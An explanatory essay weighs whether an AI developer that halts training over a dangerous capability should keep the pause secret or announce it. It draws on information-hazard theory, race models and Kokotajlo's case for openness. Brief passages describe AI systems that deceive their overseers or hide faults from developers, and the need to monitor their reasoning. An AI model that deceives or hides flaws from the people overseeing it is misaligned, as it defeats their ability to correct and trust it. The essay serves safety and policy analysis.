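# Secret and public pauses in AI development: what announcing a pause reveals

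## What an announced pause tells other people

A frontier developer is a company or state project that trains the most capable AI models of its time. Two months into training a new model, such a developer might find in testing that the half-trained model can discover and exploit unknown flaws in the software that runs power grids, far faster than any model on the market. If its managers halted the run, they could tell nobody outside the organization, tell a regulator and perhaps the safety teams at a few rivals, or publish a statement.

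The pause would be secret if the developer said nothing and public if it posted the statement. Phoning only chosen people would be limited disclosure, as would a public statement that omits part of the reason. The choice is hard because a statement that warns utilities and lawmakers also reaches competitors, intelligence services and criminals, and the developer can't control what each of them learns from it.

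### Stopping training and holding back a model

Definitions of "frontier" vary. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) applies the word loosely to models that approach or exceed the average ability of the best existing ones and that differ from other models in scale, design or mix of skills. California's AI transparency law, SB 53, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The final law kept the wording about starting, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* confirms, so the imagined company could fall under it with its model half finished.

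A training pause is a decision to stop or delay training a more capable model, for a set or indefinite period. Shevlane and colleagues recommended pausing in response to sufficiently worrying test results. A developer can get such results before a large run, by testing weaker models to forecast what the larger one will do, or during the run, by testing the model at regular intervals. A developer that pauses because of a forecast does not yet have a model with the predicted capability, and may be wrong that the larger model would have had it.

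A withheld model has already been trained. Its weights, the trained numbers that make up the model, are stored on the developer's machines, and anyone who copies them has the model. The developer's staff may be using it every day. SB 53 counts a model as deployed only when third parties get access, so a company can withhold a model from the public and still use it heavily. Of the 20 AI researchers who gave a clear answer in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half expected laboratories to keep models that can do AI research for internal use, and only a fifth expected public release. The sample is small, but the practice is plausible enough that economists now include it in their mathematical models of rivalry between AI firms. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) assumes a "deployment lag" during which a firm has a capability that its rivals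 cannot observe. A firm that announces a pause during that lag gives its rivals early news of the capability.

A developer can also do several of these things together. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed a delay in training the company's next model (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). He also disclosed a pause in general releases and limits on staff use of one model, which Johnson (2026) quoted him describing in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

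### Five things an announcement can reveal

A developer can disclose some things and keep others secret. A post from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, rejects a single axis from openness to secrecy and separates technical information (code, data, papers) from strategic information (goals, forecasts, timelines). The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Strategic implications of openness in AI development* makes finer distinctions, treating openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals separately. The announcement of a pause may likewise reveal several separate things: that a capability exists, what kind it is, who holds it, how the developer reached it, and why the developer stopped.

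An announced pause that reveals a capability exists gives other people feasibility information, meaning they learn that something can be done but not how. Rival developers and foreign states can use this most, because they no longer risk spending a year and a great deal of money on something impossible. Shevlane and colleagues recalled the saying that the most valuable secret about the atomic bomb in the 1940s was that it was possible. Defenders gain very little, because a utility that hears only that some model is dangerous does not know what to repair. Regulators and the public at least learn that they should be asking questions.

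Defenders start to benefit when they learn what kind of capability led to the pause. If the imagined company names power-grid software, utilities can audit that software and vendors can hurry their patches, but attackers also learn where to look. Shevlane and colleagues worried that published results could prompt investment in weapons programmes, hacking operations or tools for repressing citizens. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, put more weight on the benefit to outsiders who track sudden jumps in ability, and noted that Anthropic had disclosed a large leap in hacking skill for its Mythos model before releasing it. Whether naming the kind of capability does more good than harm probably depends on how fast defenders can act compared with attackers, which will differ between power grids and, say, pathogens.

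Naming the developer tells thieves and foreign intelligence services whom to target. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports that theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets was among the most common events in its role-playing exercises, though the events in such games reflect what the players found plausible, which is weak evidence about real thieves. The danger is greatest when a developer is withholding a finished model, since its weights are complete, but a half-trained model has weights too. Shevlane and colleagues pointed out that a model with a dangerous capability is usually strong in general, so competitors who learn the developer's name may conclude that they have fallen behind and cut back on safety to catch up. A regulator, however, needs the name before it can inspect anything.

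Almost nobody proposes that the developer publish its methods in full. Rivals, states and thieves could copy a training method, or the prompts and extra training that testers used to draw out the capability. But these details also have some value for safety. If one class of training methods keeps producing models that deceive their overseers, other developers need to know which class, and Shevlane and colleagues would have developers share extra detail in that case. They also imagined regulators keeping lists of high-risk or banned training approaches. For most sensitive details, Charnock and colleagues would have developers publish a summary and give the rest to regulators and other trusted parties in confidence.

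The reason for a pause is most useful to people deciding whether to respond: other developers who might pause too, regulators who might require a pause, and members of the public who want to know if they are in danger. A reason may give competitors no technical help. For example, "We found that our security was too weak to protect the next model" doesn't help a competitor build anything, though it might attract thieves. But "We found that the model can shut down a power grid" reveals both that a dangerous capability exists and what kind it is.

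### How far a pause should move a belief

Suppose the company stops and gives no reason, and outsiders notice. What should they conclude? A signal is an observable act that is likelier if some hidden fact holds, and its strength is the likelihood ratio: the probability of the act if the fact holds, divided by the probability of the act if it does not. An observer updates by multiplying:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

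Suppose outsiders think there is a 10% chance that a given developer has a dangerous capability. Suppose also that a developer pauses with probability 0.8 if it has the capability and 0.2 if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so a pause raises the odds from 1:9 to 4:9, which is a probability of 4/13, or about 31%.

Among 1,000 such developers, 100 have the capability, and 80 of those pause. Of the 900 without it, 180 pause. An observer who sees a pause is therefore looking at one of 260 developers, 80 of which have the capability.

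Developers without the capability may also pause often, for routine reasons such as faulty hardware, a change of plan or a security upgrade. If they pause with probability 0.7, the ratio falls to 0.8 / 0.7, or about 1.14. Of the 710 developers that pause, 80 have the capability, so outsiders learn almost nothing from a pause: their belief that the developer has the capability rises only from 10% to about 11%.

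Developers do sometimes pause without having found a danger. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a safety policy with two grounds for stopping. Under the policy, if the developer detects a dangerous capability, it will in the worst case pause until it has contained it. The developer will also halt if models pass certain benchmark scores before its danger tests are ready, and that kind of halt shows only that the tests are late. ABC News reported Amodei as saying that no specific security incident or concern lay behind Anthropic's delay.

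A developer's stated reason for pausing can reveal far more than the pause itself. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 developers hold a dangerous capability, and that half of them would pause and publicly name it as the reason. If 1 in 100 of the other 900 would make the same claim falsely, there would be 50 true statements and 9 false ones, so someone who hears the claim should be about 85% confident that it is true. If 10 in 100 of the others would make it, perhaps to impress investors or nudge lawmakers, there would be 90 false statements and that confidence should be only about 36%. How much people should believe an explicit warning therefore depends largely on the developer's reputation for not exaggerating.

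All these probabilities are invented, and a real observer would have to guess at them. Observers also start with different estimates. A rival whose own experiments had already led it to an estimate of 50% would move to 80% on seeing the pause in the first example. Outsiders also learn something if they can see that a developer is still training. With the first set of numbers, that should lower their estimate from 10% to about 3%.

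Frequent routine pauses let a developer stop without tipping off its rivals. But they also make an unexplained pause worthless as a warning, so a developer that wants others to take its pause seriously has to say more about it.

### Information hazards

The standard term for the worry about saying more is "information hazard". *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines this as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The word "true" distinguishes the problem from lies and propaganda. The paper lists dozens of types, three of which bear directly on pauses.

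An idea hazard is a risk from a general idea, even without the detailed data needed to carry it out. Bostrom contrasted it with a data hazard, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a bomb. He observed that just showing that something is possible can make others more likely to copy it, which is the argument against revealing that it is feasible.

An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to something that people could already have found. An adversary has to search through many possible ways to do harm. Suppose several developers have published papers on AI and power grids, and one of them then announces that it has stopped training because of this issue. The announcement adds no new idea, but adversaries learn from it which line of search is promising. A developer therefore can't assume that an announcement is harmless just because the idea behind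 it is already public.

A signalling hazard comes from what an act reveals about the person or organisation behind it. Bostrom's examples are mostly social, such as scholars who avoid a subject because it attracts cranks, but the definition also fits a pause. A company may publish no technical facts and still reveal, by stopping, that it probably has something it thinks is worth pausing for. The likelihood ratio measures how much the pause reveals.

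None of this is an argument for silence. Bostrom warned that clumsy attempts to suppress information often backfire, because an adversary who discovers them may infer that the hidden idea is valuable. He thought the best response to an information hazard is often to ignore it, and that when the danger comes from partial information, the remedy may be to release more. He also declined to estimate how common or serious the harms are, or to weigh them against the benefits of information. A developer can therefore use his categories to see what could go wrong with a statement, but not to decide whether to make it.

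One of Bostrom's military examples bears on whether to pause at all. He suggested that secrets may leak faster the further ahead a country gets, so a leading country that rushes on mainly helps its enemies advance. If AI works the same way, a developer far in front has a reason to slow down whether or not it tells anyone.

### The three positions

Some people think the imagined company should pause secretly, so that nobody learns that the capability is within reach or where to steal it. Others think it should announce the pause, because rivals cannot join a pause they do not know about and governments cannot check one.

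Some proposals fall between a secret pause and a public one, with developers telling only some people or disclosing only some of the information. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that a developer whose model fails a set of danger tests pause some of its work, and that other developers be notified and pause related work too. Shevlane and colleagues suggested that developers tell each other only that a model has passed a certain threshold of danger. SB 53 already provides a legal channel for telling government privately, since it requires large frontier developers to submit confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. However, *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025), on exchanges between government AI safety institutes, warns that sharing with more parties makes a leak more likely.

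People who agree about the danger can still disagree about whether to announce a pause, because they answer several factual questions differently. How much sooner does a rival already working on a capability reach it once it knows that someone else has it? Could the company have kept the pause secret anyway, with hundreds of staff aware of it and a large block of computers suddenly idle? Would other developers believe the announcement, and would any of them stop? In the power-grid case, could utilities repair their software in time, or would attackers who read the same warning act first?

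## The case for pausing without announcing it

Hardly anyone argues in print that a developer should pause in secret. People who worry about what AI researchers publish have mostly wanted them to hold back code, methods and test results. MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small nonprofit in Berkeley) went further than most in 2018, when it decided to keep most new results internal by default, partly because it worried that its ideas might help others build dangerous AI sooner. Staff could still decide to release a result, usually for a specific safety benefit. But MIRI described the policy in a public post, and it did not train frontier models, so the policy did not involve concealing a pause in frontier development.

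Anyone who wants to make the case for a secret pause has to assemble it from work on openness, information hazards and technology races. For the company whose half-trained model can attack power grids, the argument has four premises:

- The bare fact that such a model is possible is valuable to rivals.
- Rivals who learn it will act on it, by starting programmes of their own or by cutting safety to catch up.
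- The company's name tells thieves whose machines to attack and recruiters whose staff to approach.
- A company that stays silent can spend the pause on safety work without making its rivals go any faster.

### What the news is worth to a rival

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, wrote in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (first published in 1950) that the "largest single item of information" anyone could make public about atomic explosives was that they exist. He estimated that a scientist who knows a problem has an answer is already about halfway to finding it. Wiener thought the possibility of the bomb was the one secret the United States might have kept, and that it had given this secret away to every potential enemy.

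"Halfway" is a figure of speech, but the effect of such news on a decision is easy to work out. Suppose a rival is considering a crash programme to build the same capability. The programme costs 10 and returns 25 if the capability is feasible, and nothing if it isn't. A rival that believes with probability *p* that the capability is feasible expects to gain

25*p* − 10

which is positive when *p* is above 0.4. At a belief of 0.3 the rival expects to lose 2.5, so it stays out. If an announcement lifts its belief to 0.9, it expects to gain 12.5 and starts work. Another rival, already at 0.8 because of its own experiments, expected to gain 10 and had started anyway.

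Moving from 0.3 to 0.9 takes strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 21. But the hesitant rival only has to pass 0.4, which takes a ratio of about 1.6. An unexplained pause with a ratio of 4 would take it to 0.63, well above that threshold. If developers often pause for mundane reasons and the ratio is only 1.14, the rival ends up at about 0.33 and doesn't invest. On these invented numbers, a developer that wants to keep a hesitant rival out must hide the pause itself, not just the reason for it, unless it belongs to an industry where pauses are routine.

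The rival that had already started may respond too. Suppose it could double its spending, at a further cost of 10, and earn an extra 12 by arriving sooner if the project is feasible. Expanding is worthwhile only if the rival puts the probability of feasibility above 0.83, so at 0.8 it holds off. The same announcement would raise its estimate to nearly 0.99, and it would expand. News of feasibility has the most effect on rivals that are close to a decision and the least on those that have already committed everything they have.

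### Careless rivals, thieves and recruiters

Besides spending more, a rival can try to catch up by dropping precautions. Shevlane and colleagues saw this danger in competitors learning that they are behind. Sharing test results before a release could have the same effect, by alerting competitors to a coming product and prompting them to rush out their own. By announcing a pause made out of caution, a developer could therefore lead its rivals to take fewer precautions.

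They also warned about the materials behind a result, such as a dataset that testers wrote to measure a dangerous skill. Other people can teach a model that skill by training it on the dataset. A developer can announce a pause without publishing its datasets, but outsiders who doubt the announcement will ask for evidence, and good evidence of a dangerous capability tends to reveal part of how to create it.

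Anonymity gives some protection against theft. Suppose a thief has the means for one serious attack, and five developers look equally likely to have the model. The thief has a one-in-five chance of picking the right one, but is certain to pick it if the holder has announced itself. Rivals can also get much of the same knowledge by hiring. *Strategic implications of openness in AI development* names the movement of staff and interns between companies as an important way ideas spread, and a recruiter can learn from an announcement which company's engineers are worth a very large offer.

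### How much time silence buys

The same paper by Bostrom explains why a developer needs a lead to pause. Some of the safety work might have to wait until the rest of the system is finished, and then take six months. In a close race, a team that takes those six months may let a less careful team finish first. The more close competitors there are, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without the safeguards. A safety measure that makes a system run a hundred times slower raises the same difficulty, because only a developer with some slack can accept the slowdown.

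Bostrom argued mainly against openness about source code, algorithms and scientific ideas, which lets competitors catch up directly. Announcing a pause reveals none of these. He was undecided on openness about capabilities, which is closer to what an announcement reveals. He thought it would help society prepare and keep watch, but might also make the race worse. So his argument supports keeping pauses secret only to the extent that news of a capability helps competitors catch up, as published code does.

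Whether that matters depends on the developer's lead. Suppose again that the safety work takes six months, and that announcing the pause would bring the nearest rival to the same capability four months sooner. A developer with a nine-month lead that pauses secretly finishes the work with three months to spare. If it announces the pause, the rival arrives after five months, a month before the work is done. A developer with a fourteen-month lead has enough time even if it announces. With a four-month lead, it runs out of time even if it pauses secretly, and its only hope is that the rival stops too, which the rival has no reason to do if it hasn't heard of the pause. On these figures, a developer needs secrecy to finish in time only if its lead is between six and ten months.

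A leader's advantage also shrinks during an unannounced pause, because the cost of matching its results keeps falling. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) notes that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance per dollar of AI chips was doubling about every two years, and better algorithms were halving the computing needed for image recognition every nine months. Together, those rates would halve the cost of a given result roughly every six and a half months, so after two years a rival could match the leader's result with a thirteenth of the budget. These figures are old and cover only image recognition, and costs for frontier models may follow a different trend.

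Pilz and colleagues expected the biggest spenders to encounter dangerous capabilities first, and thought society's defences would depend on how society used the time before those capabilities spread. A company with the power-grid model could use it to find flaws in grid software before weaker models can exploit them. It could search in secret, but to get the flaws repaired it would have to talk to the people who run the software.

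### A model in which knowledge makes a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the choice between speed and safety when several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability *c* is a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winning team's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

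A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum μ determines how much skill matters. When μ is large, teams differ so much in capability that cutting corners rarely changes the winner. The paper then works out the Nash equilibrium for three levels of knowledge. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own.

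If the teams know nobody's capability, not even their own, they all choose the same safety level, μ/(*en*) for *n* teams, capped at 1, which is complete safety. If each team knows only its own capability, a team with capability *c* chooses a safety level of *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again capped at 1, so weaker teams take more risk. A reckless winner is then fairly rare when skill matters a lot, because a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too.

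If everyone knows everything, what counts is the gap between the top two teams. The leader's safety level is that gap divided by *e*, up to 1. A leader with a comfortable gap takes full precautions, while one with a rival at its heels throws them overboard, however capable both of them are. As μ grows, close races become rarer, but more slowly than races in which every team is weak. For two teams, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

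| Enmity (*e*) | Maximum capability (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in every row, but in the bottom row, where enmity is moderate and capability matters little, full public knowledge is safer than private knowledge. Armstrong and colleagues noted this exception and suggested encouraging teams to share what they know when both enmity and the importance of capability are low, and to keep it secret when either is higher.

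An announced pause moves a race from a state where each team knows only its own capability towards one where every team knows everyone's. A secret pause leaves the race where it was. It can't restore the much safer state where teams don't know even their own capability, because developers now test their models constantly and know a good deal about how capable they are. In 2013 the paper could still describe AI researchers as close to that state, since they knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was.

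The advantage is also modest, 33% against 42% in the first row, and it comes from a model with no uncertainty about who wins. Bostrom's later paper on openness cites this model to support the worry that news about capabilities makes races worse, so the two works are not independent evidence.

### When public knowledge makes a race safer

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept most of this set-up, with two states as the racers, but let luck play a part. In their version, a state's performance *k* is its capability minus its safety level, and

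P(state 1 wins) = exp(*mk*₁) / (exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂))

The number *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race, or how reliably better performance leads to victory. A state ahead by 0.2 wins about 55% of the time when *m* is 1, 77% when it is 6, and 98% when it is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches the earlier one, in which the better performer always wins.

Their results agree with the earlier paper that when enmity is strong and decisiveness is high, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge. As decisiveness falls, the order reverses. In the case they simulated, with enmity at 0.9 and capabilities between 0 and 1.44, public knowledge is riskier when decisiveness (*m*) is above 6, and private knowledge is riskier when it is below 6. As *m* approaches 0, the danger disappears in both cases because cutting corners no longer gives any advantage.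 A race in which states don't know even their own capability is never riskier than one in which each knows only its own.

Publicity leads states to compete less if it shows they are far apart, but to cut safety to get ahead if it shows they are close. When luck matters more, a leader with a close rival gains little by cutting safety, so it quickly becomes careful again. A state that knows only that it is weak keeps cutting safety for longer.

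Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with historical cases. South Africa built its first nuclear weapon in secret in 1979 and had several more by 1990, without setting off a race with its rivals. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik publicly in October 1957, and the United States, which had let its own satellite programme drift, launched a satellite four months later. Both cases favour secrecy, but the missile race of the Sputnik years favours disclosure. Soviet leaders boasted about their missiles without showing what they had, American planners believed they were far behind, and by 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues thought that credible disclosure might have prevented that build-up. They chose these cases to fit their model, so the cases show little more than that its mechanisms are possible.

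Nobody has measured *m* for AI, so its place on the scale is a matter of judgment. According to the paper, decisiveness is likely to be low early in research and in novel fields, and high near the finish or when a technology improves on an existing one. Frontier developers who scale up familiar methods and forecast the results seem nearer the decisive end. If so, the case for secrecy is stronger for a pause late in a close race between bitter rivals than for one that follows a surprise from a new method. Shevlane and colleagues cited this work as evidence for their warning about rivals who learn they are behind, but it supports the warning only for some races.

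Neither model includes the decision the paused company faces, because the racers can't stop or choose what to reveal. Emery-Xu and colleagues also fixed every state's budget in advance, so no state in their model joins a race because of news. The crash-programme example does cover joining a race in response to news, but it leaves out safety.

### Where each premise is weakest

Learning that something is feasible helps only people who doubted it. According to Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy*, some of the scientists who had built the atomic bomb insisted soon afterwards that there was "no secret to be kept", because Soviet physicists could discover the same facts for themselves. Frontier developers resemble each other even more closely than those two groups of physicists did. They train similar systems on similar chips, and Anthropic has already said publicly that its Mythos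 model made a large jump in hacking skill. A rival whose own models get better at hacking with each version probably has few doubts left. Evidence of feasibility would be more useful to rivals if it concerned a capability that nobody expected.

The crash-programme calculation of whether a rival will act counts the capability's benefits but leaves out its dangers. A developer that gives up months of progress signals to others that it fears the capability. Suppose the hesitant rival concludes that the capability is 90% likely to be feasible, but that building it carries an even chance of an accident that would cause the rival a loss of 30. The expected return on success falls from 25 to 10, and the programme has an expected loss of 1. News of the pause has then made the rival more confident that it could succeed but less willing to try. This deterrent works only if the rival believes the warning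 and would bear enough of the damage itself.

Weaker rivals may hold back for other reasons. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a related model of races between states, finds that a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

The concern that announcing a pause would show thieves which company to target assumes that they can't target every company. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and all of them are well known, so an intelligence service that can attack them all doesn't need an announcement. Secrecy protects best against thieves with small budgets, or when nobody suspected that the company had a dangerous model, and it stops protecting once word leaks out.

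The weakest premise is that silence gives developers time for safety work without any downside, because silence can make that work slower and worse. Bostrom argued that outsiders may help more with safety than with capability. Developers get plenty of objective feedback on whether a system is powerful but much less on whether it is safe, so they can more easily fool themselves about safety, and outsiders can correct them. Wiener believed in the value of the one great secret, but he had also seen secrecy delay research. During the war, three separate military projects ran into the same type of equation, which he had helped to solve. Secrecy kept them from comparing notes, and he estimated the delay at six months to a year or more. According to The New York Review of Books, he refused to work for government or industry at all after the atomic bombings because he thought secret science in their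 service led to disaster.

Outsiders also can't tell whether a company is using a secret pause well, or is still pausing. *Thoughts on the Weapon of Openness*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that secrecy lets an organisation hide its decline behind early successes, so governments should use secrecy rarely and briefly. A developer may also have selfish reasons for silence. Bostrom noted that openness about capabilities makes it easier for a government to see when to take over a leading project. A company might want to prevent a takeover whether or not it would make anyone safer.

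The biggest drawback of a secret pause may be that rivals who were going to build the same system anyway carry on, unwarned, towards the capability that alarmed the paused company. Emery-Xu and colleagues extended their model to races in which the loser's tests, and not only the winner's, can cause a disaster, and found that the risk rose at every level of knowledge. A company that stops training its own model does nothing about the one a rival is training. Even if secrecy keeps that rival from speeding up, it also withholds the best reason the rival might have had to slow down.

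## The case for announcing a pause to everyone

If the company with the power-grid model wants its rivals to stop too, it has to tell them it has stopped. But the fullest published argument for publicity is mostly about the people who know the secret. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads a small forecasting group, made it in April 2025 in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He defined AGI (artificial general intelligence) as an AI system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task.

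Kokotajlo was writing about developers that race ahead in secret, so not all of his arguments apply to developers that pause. They apply best when a company withholds a finished model but its staff keep using it, which is close to the situation he feared. They apply less well to a training pause, because a company that has stopped training is not secretly building a stronger model.

### Too few people to catch a mistake

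Kokotajlo guessed that the public typically heard of a frontier capability three to nine months after it first existed. He expected the leaders of an AGI project to lengthen that delay because they would fear a public backlash, competitors racing harder, and a forced shutdown. A few dozen people would then have to work out whether the newest systems were trustworthy. An equally small group of company leaders and some executive branch officials would read the reports and decide which concerns to dismiss and which fixes cost too much.

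In one of his examples, staff propose retraining a system so that they can monitor its reasoning. Retraining would be slow and expensive and would produce a weaker system. Nobody is sure it would work, and the existing system is probably fine anyway. A paused company faces this kind of choice when it decides whether it has fixed the problem and can start again, and it loses some of its lead with every week of doubt.

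Kokotajlo expected such groups to get some of these decisions wrong. He pointed out that SpaceX's engineers simulate each launch using well-understood physics, and their rockets have still blown up. AI developers have no comparable laws for predicting what goals a system will have after training. A system might also try to hide a fault from its developers, and one such case could be catastrophic if the system were very capable. He estimated that openness would put 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower on the problem.

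Some invented numbers show why the extra people might matter. Suppose each reviewer has a 2% chance of spotting a particular flaw. Thirty reviewers working independently would find it about 45% of the time, and 300 would find it more than 99% of the time. But colleagues share assumptions. If there is a 50% chance that a shared assumption hides the flaw from everyone at the company, 30 insiders would find it only about 23% of the time. Adding more insiders could not raise that above 50%, so doing better would require reviewers who don't share the assumption.

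Some first-hand evidence suggests that wider discussion helps. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, spent months in 2026 preparing a report on the risk of losing control of AI at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. A METR employee described the process on the blog Planned Obsolescence. The companies answered a questionnaire through their lawyers and communications staff and could redact what they had shared. A friend compared this to auditing a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors. For months, only a tiny group at METR could see and discuss everything the companies had shared. Once the redactions were settled and the group could talk to more of its peers, "a whole host of new considerations" came up.

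The post doesn't say whether any of the new considerations changed METR's conclusions, and its author has a professional interest in better access. It also describes people who had evidence to discuss, whereas an announcement alone gives outsiders nothing to examine. *Model access for third-parties*, a LessWrong post from July 2026, warns of a growing gap between the models a developer's employees can use and those available to outside safety researchers. Withholding a model widens that gap even if the developer announces the decision. This is why Kokotajlo wanted companies to publish their internal test scores and their safety case (the argument that a system is safe enough), and to give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to their internal models.

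### Who gains power from a secret

Kokotajlo's second argument applies even if the system works as intended. The few people who control it could use it to take over the government, or for smaller abuses. He thought even well-meaning leaders would be tempted. For instance, they might fear being put on trial for earlier reckless decisions if they shared power, and ask their AI how to avoid that. He had once believed that the best protection was for good people to get to AGI first, but later thought he had not taken the problem seriously enough.

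He also expected a secretive project to tell the White House, partly to protect itself. A president who learned of the project from a whistleblower might shut it down, but one who already knew about it would probably see the whistleblower as a traitor. Telling a few senior officials could therefore make a project harder to oversee.

The danger from the power-grid company depends on what it does with its half-trained model during the pause. If it deletes the model, it gains nothing it can abuse, but if it keeps the model running, it has a list, unknown to any utility or court, of ways to black out cities. An announcement would let other people ask who can use the model and for what.

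A commenter on the copy of *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* posted to the forum LessWrong doubted that publicity would spread power at all. The commenter argued that whoever decides a superhuman AI's goals holds the power. If the developers told the president, the president would decide. If they told everyone, either the government would take control or the developers would fall back on a voting scheme that works badly, because nobody knows how to combine a whole population's preferences faithfully. Someone replied that the world could pause AI development until it had found a way. The commenter answered that governments already ignore plenty of governance ideas that look great on paper.

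This is a serious objection to the hope that openness will lead to shared control of AGI, but a weaker objection to announcing a pause. Courts, legislators and journalists can obstruct an abuse of power without first agreeing on what everybody wants, as long as they know there is something to look into.

### The public's claim to be told

Kokotajlo put "unethical" in his title but made the ethical argument only implicitly, through his proposals. He wanted companies to explain to the public why they believe they are not endangering it, to invite comment, and to let employees criticise the explanation publicly without prior approval. The principle seems to be that people who bear a serious risk are owed an explanation of it, even if they cannot stop it.

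A pause complicates this, because stopping makes the public safer, and it is hard to say that a company wrongs people by secretly *not* doing something dangerous. The public has a much stronger claim to be told when the company is about to resume, since the company is then deciding on everyone's behalf that the danger has become acceptable. People who never heard of the pause can't ask what has changed. On this argument, a company could perhaps stay silent for the first weeks of a pause, but it should disclose the pause before ending it.

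### Why Kokotajlo stopped fearing publicity

Kokotajlo used to think, as the case for secrecy holds, that openness would intensify the race and that someone who cut corners on safety or used AI to seize power would win it. By 2025 he thought rivals would be "racing pretty much as hard as they can regardless", so announcing a milestone would do little to intensify the race. He also expected the Chinese government to find out whether or not the American public knew, much as Soviet spies learned about the Manhattan Project while most of Congress did not.

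Kokotajlo suspected that project leaders and officials would exaggerate the harm from openness, since a published safety case would mostly tell China's government things it already knew from spying or things that wouldn't speed up its AI development. In the interview *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, he reported that security experts at major AI companies assumed the Chinese Communist Party had probably penetrated them already. His report is second-hand, and security experts may habitually assume the worst. But if they are right, secrecy mainly withholds information from people who aren't spying on the companies.

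His proposals have since become more radical. In 2025 he favoured a compromise in which the public would know what the latest systems could do but terrorists could not get the weights. In a 2026 interview with Rodriguez and Cox, he called for AI projects to publish basically everything about how they train their models. But that proposal is part of a plan in which the United States and China first agree to slow down together, so we can infer little from it about whether one company should announce a pause while everyone else is still racing.

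The claim that rivals are already at full speed also looks less certain now. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that a security breach had forced the company to pause training. Anthropic chose to delay a model even though no incident had prompted it. Companies that can slow down are not racing as hard as they can no matter what, and a company with some slack could also speed up.

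The claim raises another problem for Kokotajlo's side, because if nothing can make rivals go faster, it may also be impossible to make them stop. Rivals could be unable to go faster but still open to stopping only if they race because they expect everyone else to, and each would prefer that all of them slowed down, as in the prisoner's dilemma in the Axios headline. News of a pause might then do little to speed them up and still give them a reason to slow down.

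### Domestic rivals who have no spies

Another commenter under the essay accepted the point about China and asked about everyone else. American companies and developers of open-weight models (which anyone can download) probably don't spy on competitors as well as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project. The commenter expected Kokotajlo's measures to speed these groups up a lot by pointing them towards the right research, helping them raise very large investments, and enabling distillation (training one model on the outputs of another).

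The respondent agreed that these are good reasons for a company not to go first, but thought the real question was what would happen if a rule made every company disclose. The respondent questioned whether American companies would spend more on safety if their domestic rivals were further behind, and whether that would outweigh the benefit of getting more people involved. The respondent also thought that people in the industry and their investors basically know what is going on already, while everyone else can easily dismiss the same rumours as hype because no credible source has confirmed them.

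The first commenter found this partly persuasive but had further worries. More sharing might speed up the whole field, or slow it down by making secret discoveries less worth paying for. Ideally, information would flow from reckless companies to careful ones and not the other way, but a careful company that publishes gives information to reckless ones. The commenter also estimated a 2% to 20% chance that public pressure would make safety spending worse.

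Much of this dispute concerns measures that go well beyond announcing a pause. An announcement alone gives nobody access to the model, so nobody can distil it. It may reveal a promising line of research, but only if the company names the capability. The effect on investment is harder to avoid, because an investor who hears that a model was too dangerous to finish may want to fund the next one. The reply also doesn't help a company acting alone, because that company bears all the disadvantages of disclosure that a rule binding everyone would spread among companies.

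### Nobody can join a pause they have not heard of

Suppose four rivals are about to build the system that alarmed the power-grid company, and each version has an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster. The paused company has cut its risk to 2%. If it stays silent, the chance of at least one disaster is about 36%, nearly all of it from the rivals. The table shows what happens if an announcement leads careful rivals to halve their risk to 5% but makes others hurry, raising their risk to 12%.

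| Response to the announcement | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|
| All four rivals take more care | 20% |
| Two take more care, two hurry | 32% |
| One takes more care, three hurry | 37% |
| All four hurry | 41% |

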